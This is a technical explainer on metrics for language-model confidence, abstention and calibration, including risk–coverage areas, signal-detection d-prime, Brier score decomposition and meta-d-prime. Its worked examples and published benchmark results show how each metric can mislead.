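AURC also weights errors at the top of the ranking heavily. If we flip each of the four answers' grades, the order becomes wrong, right, right, wrong. AUROC is still 0.5, because the right answer has higher confidence in two of the four right–wrong pairs. But AURC rises from 0.417 to 0.583, because the risk is now 100% when only the top answer is included, and that error counts at every later step.

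The same thing happens in larger tests. Among 100 ranked answers, an error in first place adds 0.052 to AURC and an error in fiftieth place adds 0.007, about a seventh as much. Traub and colleagues found a real case using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One confidence method had a better AURC than another, although the second had higher accuracy and AUROC. A handful of the second method's 446 errors, made with high confidence on ambiguous or wrongly labeled photographs, accounted for much of its worse AURC.

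Automatic graders make mistakes that can distort AURC in language model tests. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli had a human check 1,200 automatic judgments of short factual answers and found that the grader had missed 30.1% of matches, mostly because the model was wordy or the list of accepted answers was incomplete. A model may well be confident in such an answer, since it is right. When it is confident, the grader's mistake puts a false error near the top of the ranking, where AURC counts errors most.

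#### Counting errors against all questions

Selective risk is the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of answers given. Traub and colleagues replace it with generalized risk, which divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, including the ones the model declined. The area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average share of all questions that get an undetected wrong answer as coverage runs from 0 to 100%. It is 0.17 for both A and B. With this measure, an error in first place counts only about twice as much as one in fiftieth place.

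Withholding answers at random lowers generalized risk at a single threshold, just as it lowers a plain error count. The area under the generalized risk–coverage curve avoids this weakness by averaging over every possible coverage, so choosing a low coverage does not improve a model's score.

AUGRC has an exact relationship to AUROC and accuracy, which I write here as *a*:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

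Higher accuracy or higher AUROC always lowers AUGRC, but doesn't always lower AURC. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence methods on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

AUGRC still mixes accuracy with ranking, and G has the best value in the table. Traub and colleagues intend this mix because a system can prevent undetected errors either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. That is reasonable for choosing a system to deploy. To find out whether training improved discrimination, one would subtract the second term and divide by *a*(1 − *a*), which leaves 1 − AUROC. The areas therefore add nothing to AUROC on that question, but the curve shows at which levels of coverage an improvement occurs. Two models with equal AUROC can have curves that cross.

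### Scoring a model that only abstains

A trained model that abstains but states no confidence has only one point on a risk–coverage plot, not a curve. If the original model does state confidence, that point can still be compared with the original's curve to see whether the trained model has lower selective risk at the same coverage.

That check uses only the answers the models gave. A forced-answer pass supplies grades for the withheld answers too, and two shares then describe what the model did:

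- *H* is the share of its wrong answers that it withheld.
- *F* is the share of its right answers that it withheld.

Good abstention means a high *H* and a low *F*. More hedging tends to raise both. Signal detection theory separates these effects by converting each share to a position on a normal curve. The function z gives the number of standard deviations below which that share of the curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Discrimination and the criterion are then

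d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

In terms of the two hills, d′ is the distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower value here means more willingness to abstain. (Meta-d′ is a different measure, which relates confidence to performance on the task itself.)

| Model | *H* | *F* | d′ | Criterion |
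|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18/40 = 0.45 | 12/60 = 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| C | 28/40 = 0.70 | 12/60 = 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| D | 12/40 = 0.30 | 18/60 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.52 |

B and D have nearly the same criterion, so the difference between them shows up only in d′.

With its threshold at 0.5, model A withholds nothing, so both shares are zero and z is undefined. Researchers often avoid this by adding half a count to each category, as Cacioli does. That would give A a d′ of about 0.15, which reflects only the unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. A before-and-after comparison using this figure would show d′ rising from 0.15 for A to 0.72 for B, although both models rank their answers identically. A's d′ is also 0.72 when its threshold is 0.9.

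#### The assumption behind a single point

The formula for d′ assumes that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. Under that assumption, moving the threshold changes *H* and *F* but not d′. Otherwise, d′ changes with the threshold, so a model that only hedges more can appear to discriminate better.

The assumption of equal widths may not hold. Cacioli tested it on three small open models, using the average log-probability of each answer's text as the confidence. If the widths were equal, plotting the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers against each other on z scales would give a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, so confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. On trivia questions at temperature 1, the slopes were 0.57, 0.63 and 0.78. Abstentions might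 behave differently from log-probabilities.

The resulting error can be large. For example, with two fixed hills and a slope of 0.6, a model that withholds 30% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones has a d′ of 0.79. At a lower threshold, it withholds 70% and 25%, and d′ is 1.21. This rise of 0.42 comes only from abstaining more often, and it is almost two-thirds of the difference between B and C.

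Cacioli uses a corrected measure, d<sub>a</sub>, that allows the two distributions to have unequal widths, but it requires the slope, which can't be estimated from a single point. Estimating the slope requires the same model's abstentions at several thresholds, for instance under prompts that state different penalties for errors, provided the prompts change how often it abstains. Without such data, it is safer to compare *H* and *F* directly at matched coverage. If accuracy on the forced answers is also equal, a higher *H* implies a lower *F*, and the comparison requires no assumption about the distributions.

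A single point also doesn't determine the rest of the curve. B's d′ of 0.72 would imply an AUROC of 0.69 if its confidence were normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, but the split between answered and abstained questions alone gives only 0.625. The higher figure assumes that B could also rank answers within each group, which can't be checked from its abstentions.

A model trained to abstain may keep abstaining in the forced-answer pass, or answer less accurately than it could. If it gets questions wrong that it could have answered correctly, *H* rises and the abstentions look better than they were. It helps to also force answers to some questions the model answered without being forced, and to check that its accuracy on those doesn't drop.

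### Two successive Claude models

Developers now commonly publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. One source of these figures is AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from six domains that the model must answer from memory. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. On the running example, A scores 20, B 26, C 36 and D 14. B scores six points higher than A only because of its threshold.

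Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the public part of this test. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the error bars.

The net score barely changed, so right and wrong answers increased by about the same amount, which means the added answers were right only about half the time. The models' answers as a whole were much more accurate. With a net score of 0.57, a model that answered every question would be right 78.5% of the time, and one that declined some would be right more often on the rest. We would expect this pattern if Mythos 5.1 had simply lowered its threshold for answering, because the added answers would be the ones with the lowest confidence.

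The same figures fit other explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model gave 65 right answers and 8 wrong ones and declined 27 questions, while the newer one gave 69 right and 12 wrong and declined 19. Both have a net score of 57. Suppose also that in a forced-answer pass the older model gets 8 of its 27 declined questions right, for a d′ of 1.76. The newer model's d′ then depends on its 19 declined questions:

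| Declined questions it would get right | Newer model's accuracy on all questions | *H* | *F* | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 19 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 2.44 |
| 4 of 19 | 73% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| 12 of 19 | 81% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The middle row shows a model that moved along its risk–coverage curve. Compared with the older model, the model in the first row has less knowledge and better discrimination, and the one in the last row has more knowledge and worse discrimination. All three models would have the same published shares.

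Accuracy figures don't settle the question either. On an earlier version of the test's questions, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, recorded 67% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for Fable 5, both at their highest effort setting. Accuracy here is the share of all questions, including declined ones, that the model answers correctly, so a model can raise it by guessing more often, without knowing anything new.

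The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has the opposite problem. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. If the model would have answered every declined question wrong, this would equal 1 − *H*. In practice it would have answered some of them right, and declining those lowers the rate too. On the running example, the rate is 100% for A, 42% for B, 23% for C and 48% for D, so random abstention cuts it by more than half. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. It must have declined or only partly answered about 99% of the questions it didn't get right, but a model could do this by declining often, without being able to choose which questions to decline.

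The same limit applies to larger differences between models. Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% accuracy and a net score of 46 on version 1.1, which implies 22% wrong answers and 10% declined or partial ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partial. Leaving partial answers aside, Fable 5.1 had a selective risk of 24% at 90% coverage, and Carbon had a selective risk of 7% at 63% coverage.

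If Fable 5.1 had withheld more answers until its coverage matched Carbon's 63%, its risk could have been anywhere from zero, if it withheld all its wrong answers first, to 24%, if it withheld answers at random. Carbon's risk of 7% is within that range, so Fable 5.1's could be higher or lower. Fable 5.1's confidence in each answer would be enough to calculate its risk at 63% coverage and compare the two models there. Measuring how well either model chose which questions to decline would still require a run in which it had to answer every question.

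## How much of a better Brier score comes from better discrimination?

AUROC and the risk–coverage curve depend only on how a model ranks its answers by confidence. The Brier score also depends on the confidence values themselves. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 0.95 confidence, a right answer contributes (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, and a wrong one contributes 0.95², or 0.9025. Papers on calibration training often report the Brier score, which can also serve as a confidence reward.

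Model A has a Brier score of 0.3325, B has 0.223 and C has 0.18. B ranks its answers exactly as A does, but its improvement over A is more than two-thirds as large as C's. A lower Brier score is therefore weak evidence of better discrimination unless we know what caused the drop. The standard method for finding the cause was published in 1973 by Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, for judging weather forecasts.

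### Splitting the score into three terms

Murphy's method sorts the answers into groups that share the same stated confidence. For each group, let *w* be its share of all answers, *p* the confidence the model states and *q* the share of its answers that are right. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the whole test. A right answer contributes (1 − *p*)² and a wrong one *p*², so the group's average is

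*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The (*p* − *q*)² part is zero if the stated confidence matches the group's accuracy. The *q*(1 − *q*) part remains even then, because the group still mixes right and wrong answers. It is largest when half of them are right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) completes the derivation by averaging this remainder over all groups, which gives *a*(1 − *a*) minus the variance of *q* between groups. The whole score is therefore

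Brier = Σ *w*(*p* − *q*)² − Σ *w*(*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*),

where each sum runs over the groups.

- The reliability term, Σ *w*(*p* − *q*)², measures miscalibration. Despite its name, lower is better.
- The resolution term, Σ *w*(*q* − *a*)², measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. Higher is better, and it is zero if every group is equally accurate.
- The uncertainty term, *a*(1 − *a*), depends only on accuracy.

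For A, the 0.95 group is right 68.6% of the time and the 0.85 group is right 40% of the time. Reliability is 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.686)² + 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.40)² = 0.1096. Resolution is 0.7 × (0.686 − 0.60)² + 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.60)² = 0.0171.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1096 | 0.0171 | 0.24 | 0.3325 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.0171 | 0.24 | 0.2230 | 0.01 |
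| C | 0 | 0.0600 | 0.24 | 0.1800 | 0 |
| Always states 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.2400 | 0 |

The Brier score falls by 0.1525 from A to C. Better calibration accounts for 0.1096 of that, or 72%, and better discrimination for the other 0.0429. B gets almost all of the calibration gain by relabeling A's two groups, which leaves resolution unchanged.

### A model that always states its accuracy

The last row of the table describes a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and states 0.60 confidence every time. Its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score equals the uncertainty term.

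Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure this lack of discrimination. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. The constant model's answers all fall in one bin with no gap, so its ECE is a perfect 0. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to justify reporting AUROC alongside ECE. ECE is roughly equivalent to the reliability term, with absolute gaps instead of squared ones, and has no counterpart to resolution.

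The Brier score penalizes the constant model for its lack of resolution, but that penalty can be much smaller than the gain from better calibration. If training turned A into the constant model, A would lose all its discrimination, yet its Brier score would improve by 0.0925, about twice what C gains from better discrimination. Its ECE would fall from 0.32 to 0.

Two confidence scores for the same model can have similar Brier scores even when one discriminates much better. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several confidence scores for the answers of a model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, a resolution of only 0.012 and a Brier score of 0.15. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.22, a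 resolution of 0.064 and a Brier score of 0.16. A constant confidence equal to the average accuracy also had a Brier score of 0.16.

The classifier does no better than the stated confidence on ECE or Brier score, mainly because it is miscalibrated, which a remapping can correct. Removing its reliability term of 0.07 would lower its Brier score to about 0.09, while the stated confidence's score would stay near 0.15.

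*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found a similar conflict in five Qwen2.5 models. On the 842 questions where both signals could be compared, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, and agreement between sampled answers had an ECE of 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%. Here the Brier score did favor the more discriminating signal, with 0.147 for agreement and 0.171 for stated confidence. These figures pool several models and datasets, so some of the resolution may come from differences in accuracy between them.

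### The recalibrated baseline

It is fairer to compare the trained model with a recalibrated baseline when judging whether training did more than relabel confidence. This baseline is the model before calibration training, with its confidence remapped by a fixed increasing function. Researchers fit the function on graded answers to held-out questions, then apply it to the test questions.

This baseline is closely related to the decomposition. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that all three terms are differences between the Brier scores of three sets of confidences: the model's stated confidences, those confidences after recalibration, and a constant equal to the overall accuracy.

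- Reliability = stated − recalibrated
- Resolution = constant − recalibrated
- Uncertainty = constant

After recalibration, A's confidences are 0.686 and 0.40, and its Brier score is 0.2229. Subtracting this score from A's original 0.3325 gives the reliability term, and subtracting it from 0.24 gives the resolution term. B scores 0.2230, which is no better than recalibrated A, so it shows no gain in discrimination. C's score is 0.0429 better than recalibrated A's, and this difference is exactly C's gain in resolution.

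#### Choosing the function

Temperature scaling is the simplest common choice. It converts each confidence *p* to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and divides the result by a single fitted number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5 but can't push any past it, so it can't lower the confidence of A's 0.85 group to match its 40% accuracy. The best temperature for A is about 5, which gives confidences of 0.64 and 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.234.

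B's 0.223 beats this baseline even though B and A rank their answers identically, because temperature scaling can't remove enough of A's miscalibration. Beating a baseline is evidence of better discrimination only if the recalibration function is flexible enough to remove most of the original model's miscalibration. For A, adding a second fitted number that shifts all the log-odds up or down would be enough.

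Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It starts with the held-out accuracy at each confidence value. Wherever accuracy drops from one confidence value to the next higher one, it merges the two and gives both their pooled accuracy, repeating until no drops remain. Merging creates ties, which can change AUROC slightly.

#### Remapping both models

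A trained model can also score worse than the baseline despite better discrimination. Suppose a version of C states 0.95 and 0.60 instead of 0.80 and 0.30. It has C's resolution but is overconfident, and its Brier score of 0.2295 is worse than recalibrated A's 0.2229. The trained model should therefore be remapped too, using the same method and held-out questions. If the two models are equally accurate, the difference between their remapped scores then reflects discrimination.

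Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, compared four ways of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days. The forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had the worst Brier score, 0.266, while a constant forecast would have scored 0.244. But its discrimination term was the second best of the four. Isotonic remapping would lower its score to 0.200, below the 0.206 of the best forecast before remapping. The 0.200 is somewhat too good because they fitted the remapping on the same 86 days they scored, which a held-out fit would avoid.

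### How grouping distorts the terms

The decomposition is exact when each group contains a single confidence value. If a model uses many values, researchers usually sort them into bins and treat each bin as a group. Binning can make discrimination appear to improve when the confidence values have only been relabeled.

With five equal-width bins, both of A's confidences fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, so A's measured resolution is zero. B's confidences of 0.70 and 0.40 fall in different bins, so its resolution is 0.0171. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show a resolution gain of 0.0171 from training, although the ranking never changed. This error is a real risk for language models because many start with nearly all their confidences near the top of the scale, and training often spreads them out.

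Binning also stops the three terms from adding up to the Brier score. A's binned terms sum to 0.3424 instead of 0.3325. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the gap consists of two further terms, the variance of the confidences within each bin and a term that reflects how those confidences vary with correctness. In their example of sea-surface temperature forecasts, the usual three terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins.

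The gap may matter for stated confidence even with ten bins. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a gap of 0.003 to 0.006 for reasoning models' stated confidence, which is up to a third of A's resolution. Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms that make up the gap to resolution, while Siegert's score differences include them in reliability, so the same data can give two different resolution figures.

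Using more bins introduces a different error. The accuracy in a small bin varies by chance, and the resolution formula counts that variation as discrimination. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% accuracy and assigns each of 20 confidence values to five answers at random. Its expected resolution is about 0.046, nearly three times A's, although its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right. With 10,000 questions and the same 20 values, the expected resolution would be only about 0.0005.

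*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that in the extreme case where every answer has its own confidence value, resolution equals uncertainty, its maximum, and reliability equals the whole Brier score. This happens whether the model's confidence is informative or random. Training that teaches a model to use more distinct values can therefore raise measured resolution without improving discrimination.

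#### Correcting for sample size

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard formulas tend to overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. No decomposition can be completely unbiased, but their decomposition has smaller biases. It estimates how much each group's accuracy varies by chance, subtracts that from both reliability and resolution, and makes a small further adjustment to resolution and uncertainty.

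Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets of 250 forecasts each, with six possible confidence values. The true resolution was 0.0292. The standard estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, or about 11%, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0003.

In the running example, the correction lowers A's resolution from 0.0171 to 0.0149 and C's from 0.0600 to 0.0586. The difference between them barely changes. But B's reliability becomes −0.0045, even though an average of squared gaps can't be negative. With only 100 questions, such small terms are mostly noise, so a paper should report confidence intervals with them.

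Another way to deal with this problem is to fit the remapping on held-out questions. For the random model with 20 confidence values, the remapping would be fitted to chance differences in the held-out set, which would make the confidences worse on the questions being scored. If the held-out set also had 100 questions, the model's estimated resolution would be about −0.05 instead of 0.046. A negative estimate means the remapping did worse than a constant confidence, so it is no evidence of discrimination.

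Isotonic regression determines the groups from the data, so there is no need to choose bins. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for one of their rain forecasts, switching between nine, ten and eleven bins changed the plot drastically. The terms from isotonic regression add up exactly to the Brier score, and they are never negative if the regression is fitted on the test set itself. They agree with Murphy's terms when the model uses distinct confidence values and accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

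### When accuracy changes

Above 50% accuracy, the uncertainty term falls as accuracy rises, from 0.24 at 60% to 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. Model G, with 80% accuracy and no discrimination, would score 0.16 if it always stated 0.80, which beats C's 0.18. Below 50%, the term rises with accuracy. A model that improves from 30% to 50% adds 0.04 to its uncertainty term, so answering more questions correctly can worsen its Brier score.

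Accuracy also affects resolution, because resolution can't exceed uncertainty. At 90% accuracy, even a perfect ranking has a resolution of at most 0.09. A resolution of 0.06 would be a quarter of the maximum for C but two-thirds for a model with 90% accuracy.

### When resolution and AUROC disagree

Murphy's resolution term does not depend on whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Suppose a model states 0.9 on 50 answers, of which 20 are right, and 0.6 on another 50, of which 40 are right. Its resolution is 0.04, more than twice A's, because the two groups differ widely in accuracy. Its AUROC is only 0.29, because the model is more confident in the group it gets right less often. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and reduce resolution to zero.

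Resolution and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about discrimination even when higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. For example, a model might give low confidence to eight answers, all wrong, and the same high confidence to the other 92, of which 60 are right.

| Model | AUROC | Resolution | Selective risk at 92% coverage | Selective risk at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.017 | 38.3% | 31.4% |
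| Flags eight errors | 0.600 | 0.031 | 34.8% | 34.8% |

Model A has the higher AUROC, but the other model has almost twice the resolution. Eight flagged errors can affect only 480 of the 2,400 pairs of right and wrong answers that determine AUROC. Resolution depends on the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so a small group that is always wrong adds a lot to it.

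*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) uses a concept, sufficiency, that explains when such conflicts can't occur. One model's confidence is sufficient for another's if randomly relabeling the first can reproduce the second. C is sufficient for A because randomly moving 10% of C's high-confidence answers to the low group and 40% of its low-confidence answers to the high group gives the same counts as A on average. Random relabeling can't add information, so C has at least as much resolution as A under every strictly proper score, meaning any score whose expected value is best only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. C also has a higher AUROC.

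Neither A nor the model that flags eight errors is sufficient for the other, and their risk–coverage curves cross. The second model is better for a user who wants to withhold only a few answers, and A is better for one who can withhold 30%.

Two models can have similar Brier scores and AUROCs but differ in self-knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained confidence estimators for Olmo 3 7B in different ways. On the full set of trivia questions, two of the estimators had nearly the same Brier scores (0.131 and 0.132) and AUROCs (0.890 and 0.887). But on the questions that only one of two checkpoints answered correctly, their AUROCs were 0.795 and 0.757.

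## What happens to the comparison when accuracy changes too?

Most of the examples so far kept the model's answers fixed, so only its confidence or abstentions could differ. Reinforcement learning usually changes the answers too, which means AUROC is measured on a different set of right and wrong answers after training. Because some errors are easier to spot than others, AUROC can change even if the model judges its own answers no better or worse than before.

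### The same self-monitoring with different errors

Model C states high confidence in 48 of its 60 right answers and in 12 of its 40 wrong ones. Suppose further training corrects 20 of the wrong answers in which it had stated low confidence. It now states high confidence in 16 of these 20 new right answers, the same 80% rate as for its old ones. Its confidence in the other 80 answers doesn't change.

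Suppose instead that training damages C, and C replaces 20 of its right answers, 16 of them high-confidence, with obvious nonsense stated with low confidence. The other 80 answers again stay the same.

| Version of C | Accuracy | Right answers (high, low) | Wrong answers (high, low) | AUROC | Selective risk if it withholds low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 48, 12 | 12, 28 | 0.75 | 20% |
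| Learns 20 answers | 80% | 64, 16 | 12, 8 | 0.60 | 16% |
| Loses 20 answers | 40% | 32, 8 | 12, 48 | 0.80 | 27% |

The version that learned something has the lowest AUROC because most of its low-confidence errors are gone, and 12 of the 20 errors that remain have high confidence. The damaged version has the highest AUROC because its 20 new errors are easy to tell from right answers. But a user who discards low-confidence answers is left with the same 12 errors from all three versions, and gets the most right answers from the version that learned something.

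Something similar can happen without any training. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Base on trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, but AUROC rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.071 to 0.146. Cacioli attributes the rise to a wider spread of confidence scores rather than better knowledge. The new errors may also have been easy to spot, because the confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's text, which tends to be low when the answer is made of unlikely words.

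### An ideal observer as the yardstick

Fleming and Lau (2014) explain psychologists' standard correction for tasks with two possible answers in *How to measure metacognition*. It fits one of the tasks that Servajean and Servajean gave to language models well. The model reads a sentence and has to decide whether the researchers have deleted a "the" from it. The two hills now represent intact sentences and sentences with a missing "the", instead of right and wrong answers.

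The calculation begins with how well the model does the task itself. The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. The task-level d′ has the same form as the d′ for abstentions:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 2.

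The next step is to work out what confidence an ideal observer with that d′ would state. Let *x* be the evidence from one sentence, measured from the midpoint between the hills. An unbiased observer chooses the side that *x* falls on, and its chance of being right is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−d′|x|</sup>).

At the midpoint this is 50%, a pure guess. One standard deviation away, with d′ at 2, it is 88%. An ideal observer states exactly this number, so its d′ determines how often it states each confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. Its AUROC follows:

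| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

AUROC rises here as task performance improves, even though self-monitoring is perfect in every row. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) explains this intuitively: a weaker performer has to guess more often, and no performer can tell which of its guesses will turn out right. In the Model C example, learning lowered AUROC. So there is no general rule for how much AUROC should change when accuracy rises, or even in which direction.

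Meta-d′ is the d′ of the ideal observer whose confidence best fits the confidence the model stated. Software usually estimates it by maximum likelihood, adjusting the observer's d′ and the thresholds between confidence levels to make the observed counts as probable as possible. Suppose a model has a task-level d′ of 2 but separates its right and wrong answers only as well as an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. Its meta-d′ is 1, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence that went into the choice. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence.

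### Three language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Besides doing the missing-word task, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative and whether it came from speech or writing. Each task had at least 10,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings reflected only some of the evidence behind its answers.

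Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC followed d′ closely (a rank correlation of 0.9). GPT-5's AUROC was 0.87 for sentiment, 0.73 for speech or writing and 0.77 for the missing word, but its ratios for the same tasks (0.86, 0.87 and 0.83) didn't differ significantly. The two measures can even give opposite rankings, as when DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

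Task performance probably explains only part of these AUROC gaps. GPT-5's meta-d′ was 2.77 for sentiment and 2.00 for speech or writing. Ideal observers with those values would have AUROCs of about 0.88 and 0.80, a gap of 0.08, but the observed gap was 0.15. Ties may account for much of the rest, because the models used the full five-point scale only on the sentiment task.

### How far to trust the ratio

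The ratio removes most, but not all, of the dependence on accuracy. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from human volunteers. AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions, while the ratio fell by 0.18. Guggenmos also found that the ratio fell slightly as performance rose. If training makes a model more accurate, a small drop in the ratio could therefore be an artifact of the higher accuracy.

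The ratio is also noisy. Guggenmos found that among people who had completed at least 400 trials and performed clearly above chance, 2.4% still had a negative ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 4% had a negative ratio and 10% had one above 1.5. When Rahnev compared the same people's ratios on different days, using 400 trials each time, the reliability was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Language models can answer thousands of questions, which greatly reduces this noise.

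More questions help less when d′ is close to zero. At 52% accuracy on a two-choice task, d′ is about 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in meta-d′ changes the ratio meta-d′/d′ by about 1. When d′ is 2, the same error changes it by 0.05. A before-and-after comparison should also use the same program for both models, because different fitting routines can give different estimates. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026) report that estimates for individual people from *metasignal*, their Python package for all 17 measures, differ from those of an older program by up to about 0.14 for this reason.

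A more basic problem is that the ideal observer calculation assumes items of roughly equal difficulty, while language model benchmarks mix questions the model can answer reliably with questions it can't. Suppose a model can reliably answer 68% of the questions on a two-choice test and picks at random on the other 32%. It gets 84% right, so its d′ is about 2. If it gives high confidence on the first group and low confidence on the second, its AUROC is 0.90, well above the ideal observer's 0.80, and its ratio exceeds 1. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, discusses a similar case as a warning that d′ doesn't fully describe how someone performs a task.

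#### Questions without two options

Most tests of calibration training use open questions, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing between two options, so there is no task-level d′. Researchers can still give the software a table of right and wrong answers by confidence level, but it then computes both d′ and meta-d′ from that table. Cacioli points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this forces the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ to be close to 1, however well or badly the model monitors itself.

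Cacioli used the ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper but has since dropped it. The old ratios ranked the models almost exactly by the relative widths of their two confidence distributions (a rank correlation of 0.95), so they mainly measured the shape of those distributions. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) still builds on the earlier approach.

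### The share of uncertainty that confidence removes

Dayan proposes a measure based on information theory that doesn't need two options. If a model has accuracy *a*, the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, in bits, is

H(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*).

Uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For Model C it is 0.97 bits. It is 0.72 bits among C's high-confidence answers, 80% of which are right, and 0.88 bits among its low-confidence answers, 30% of which are right. The weighted average is 0.79 bits, so knowing C's confidence removes about 0.19 bits, or 19% of the uncertainty. For Models A and B, knowing the confidence removes only 5%.

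The calculation is much like dividing the Brier score's resolution term by its uncertainty term, but it uses entropies instead of squared gaps. Like resolution, the result doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. Using more confidence levels can also raise it, which Dayan considers an advantage because finer ratings are more useful. Model E, which splits one of A's two groups, scores 9%, compared with 5% for A. To correct for chance variation within small groups, researchers shuffle the confidence scores many times and subtract the average result for the shuffled data.

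Dividing by the total uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of changing errors either, because it adjusts for how much uncertainty there is but not for which errors remain. The share falls from 19% to 3% for the version of C that learned 20 answers, and rises to 28% for the damaged version. Dayan's other version divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide, which again relies on the two-choice task.

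#### The correlation with gains from abstaining

Cacioli applied the measure to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 224,000 answers to factual questions and the log-probability of each answer as its confidence. On trivia questions, confidence removed 15% of the uncertainty for Gemma-2-9B, the lowest of the four, and 30% for Llama-3-8B-Base, the highest. On both datasets, the measure ranked the models' discrimination in the same order as AUROC.

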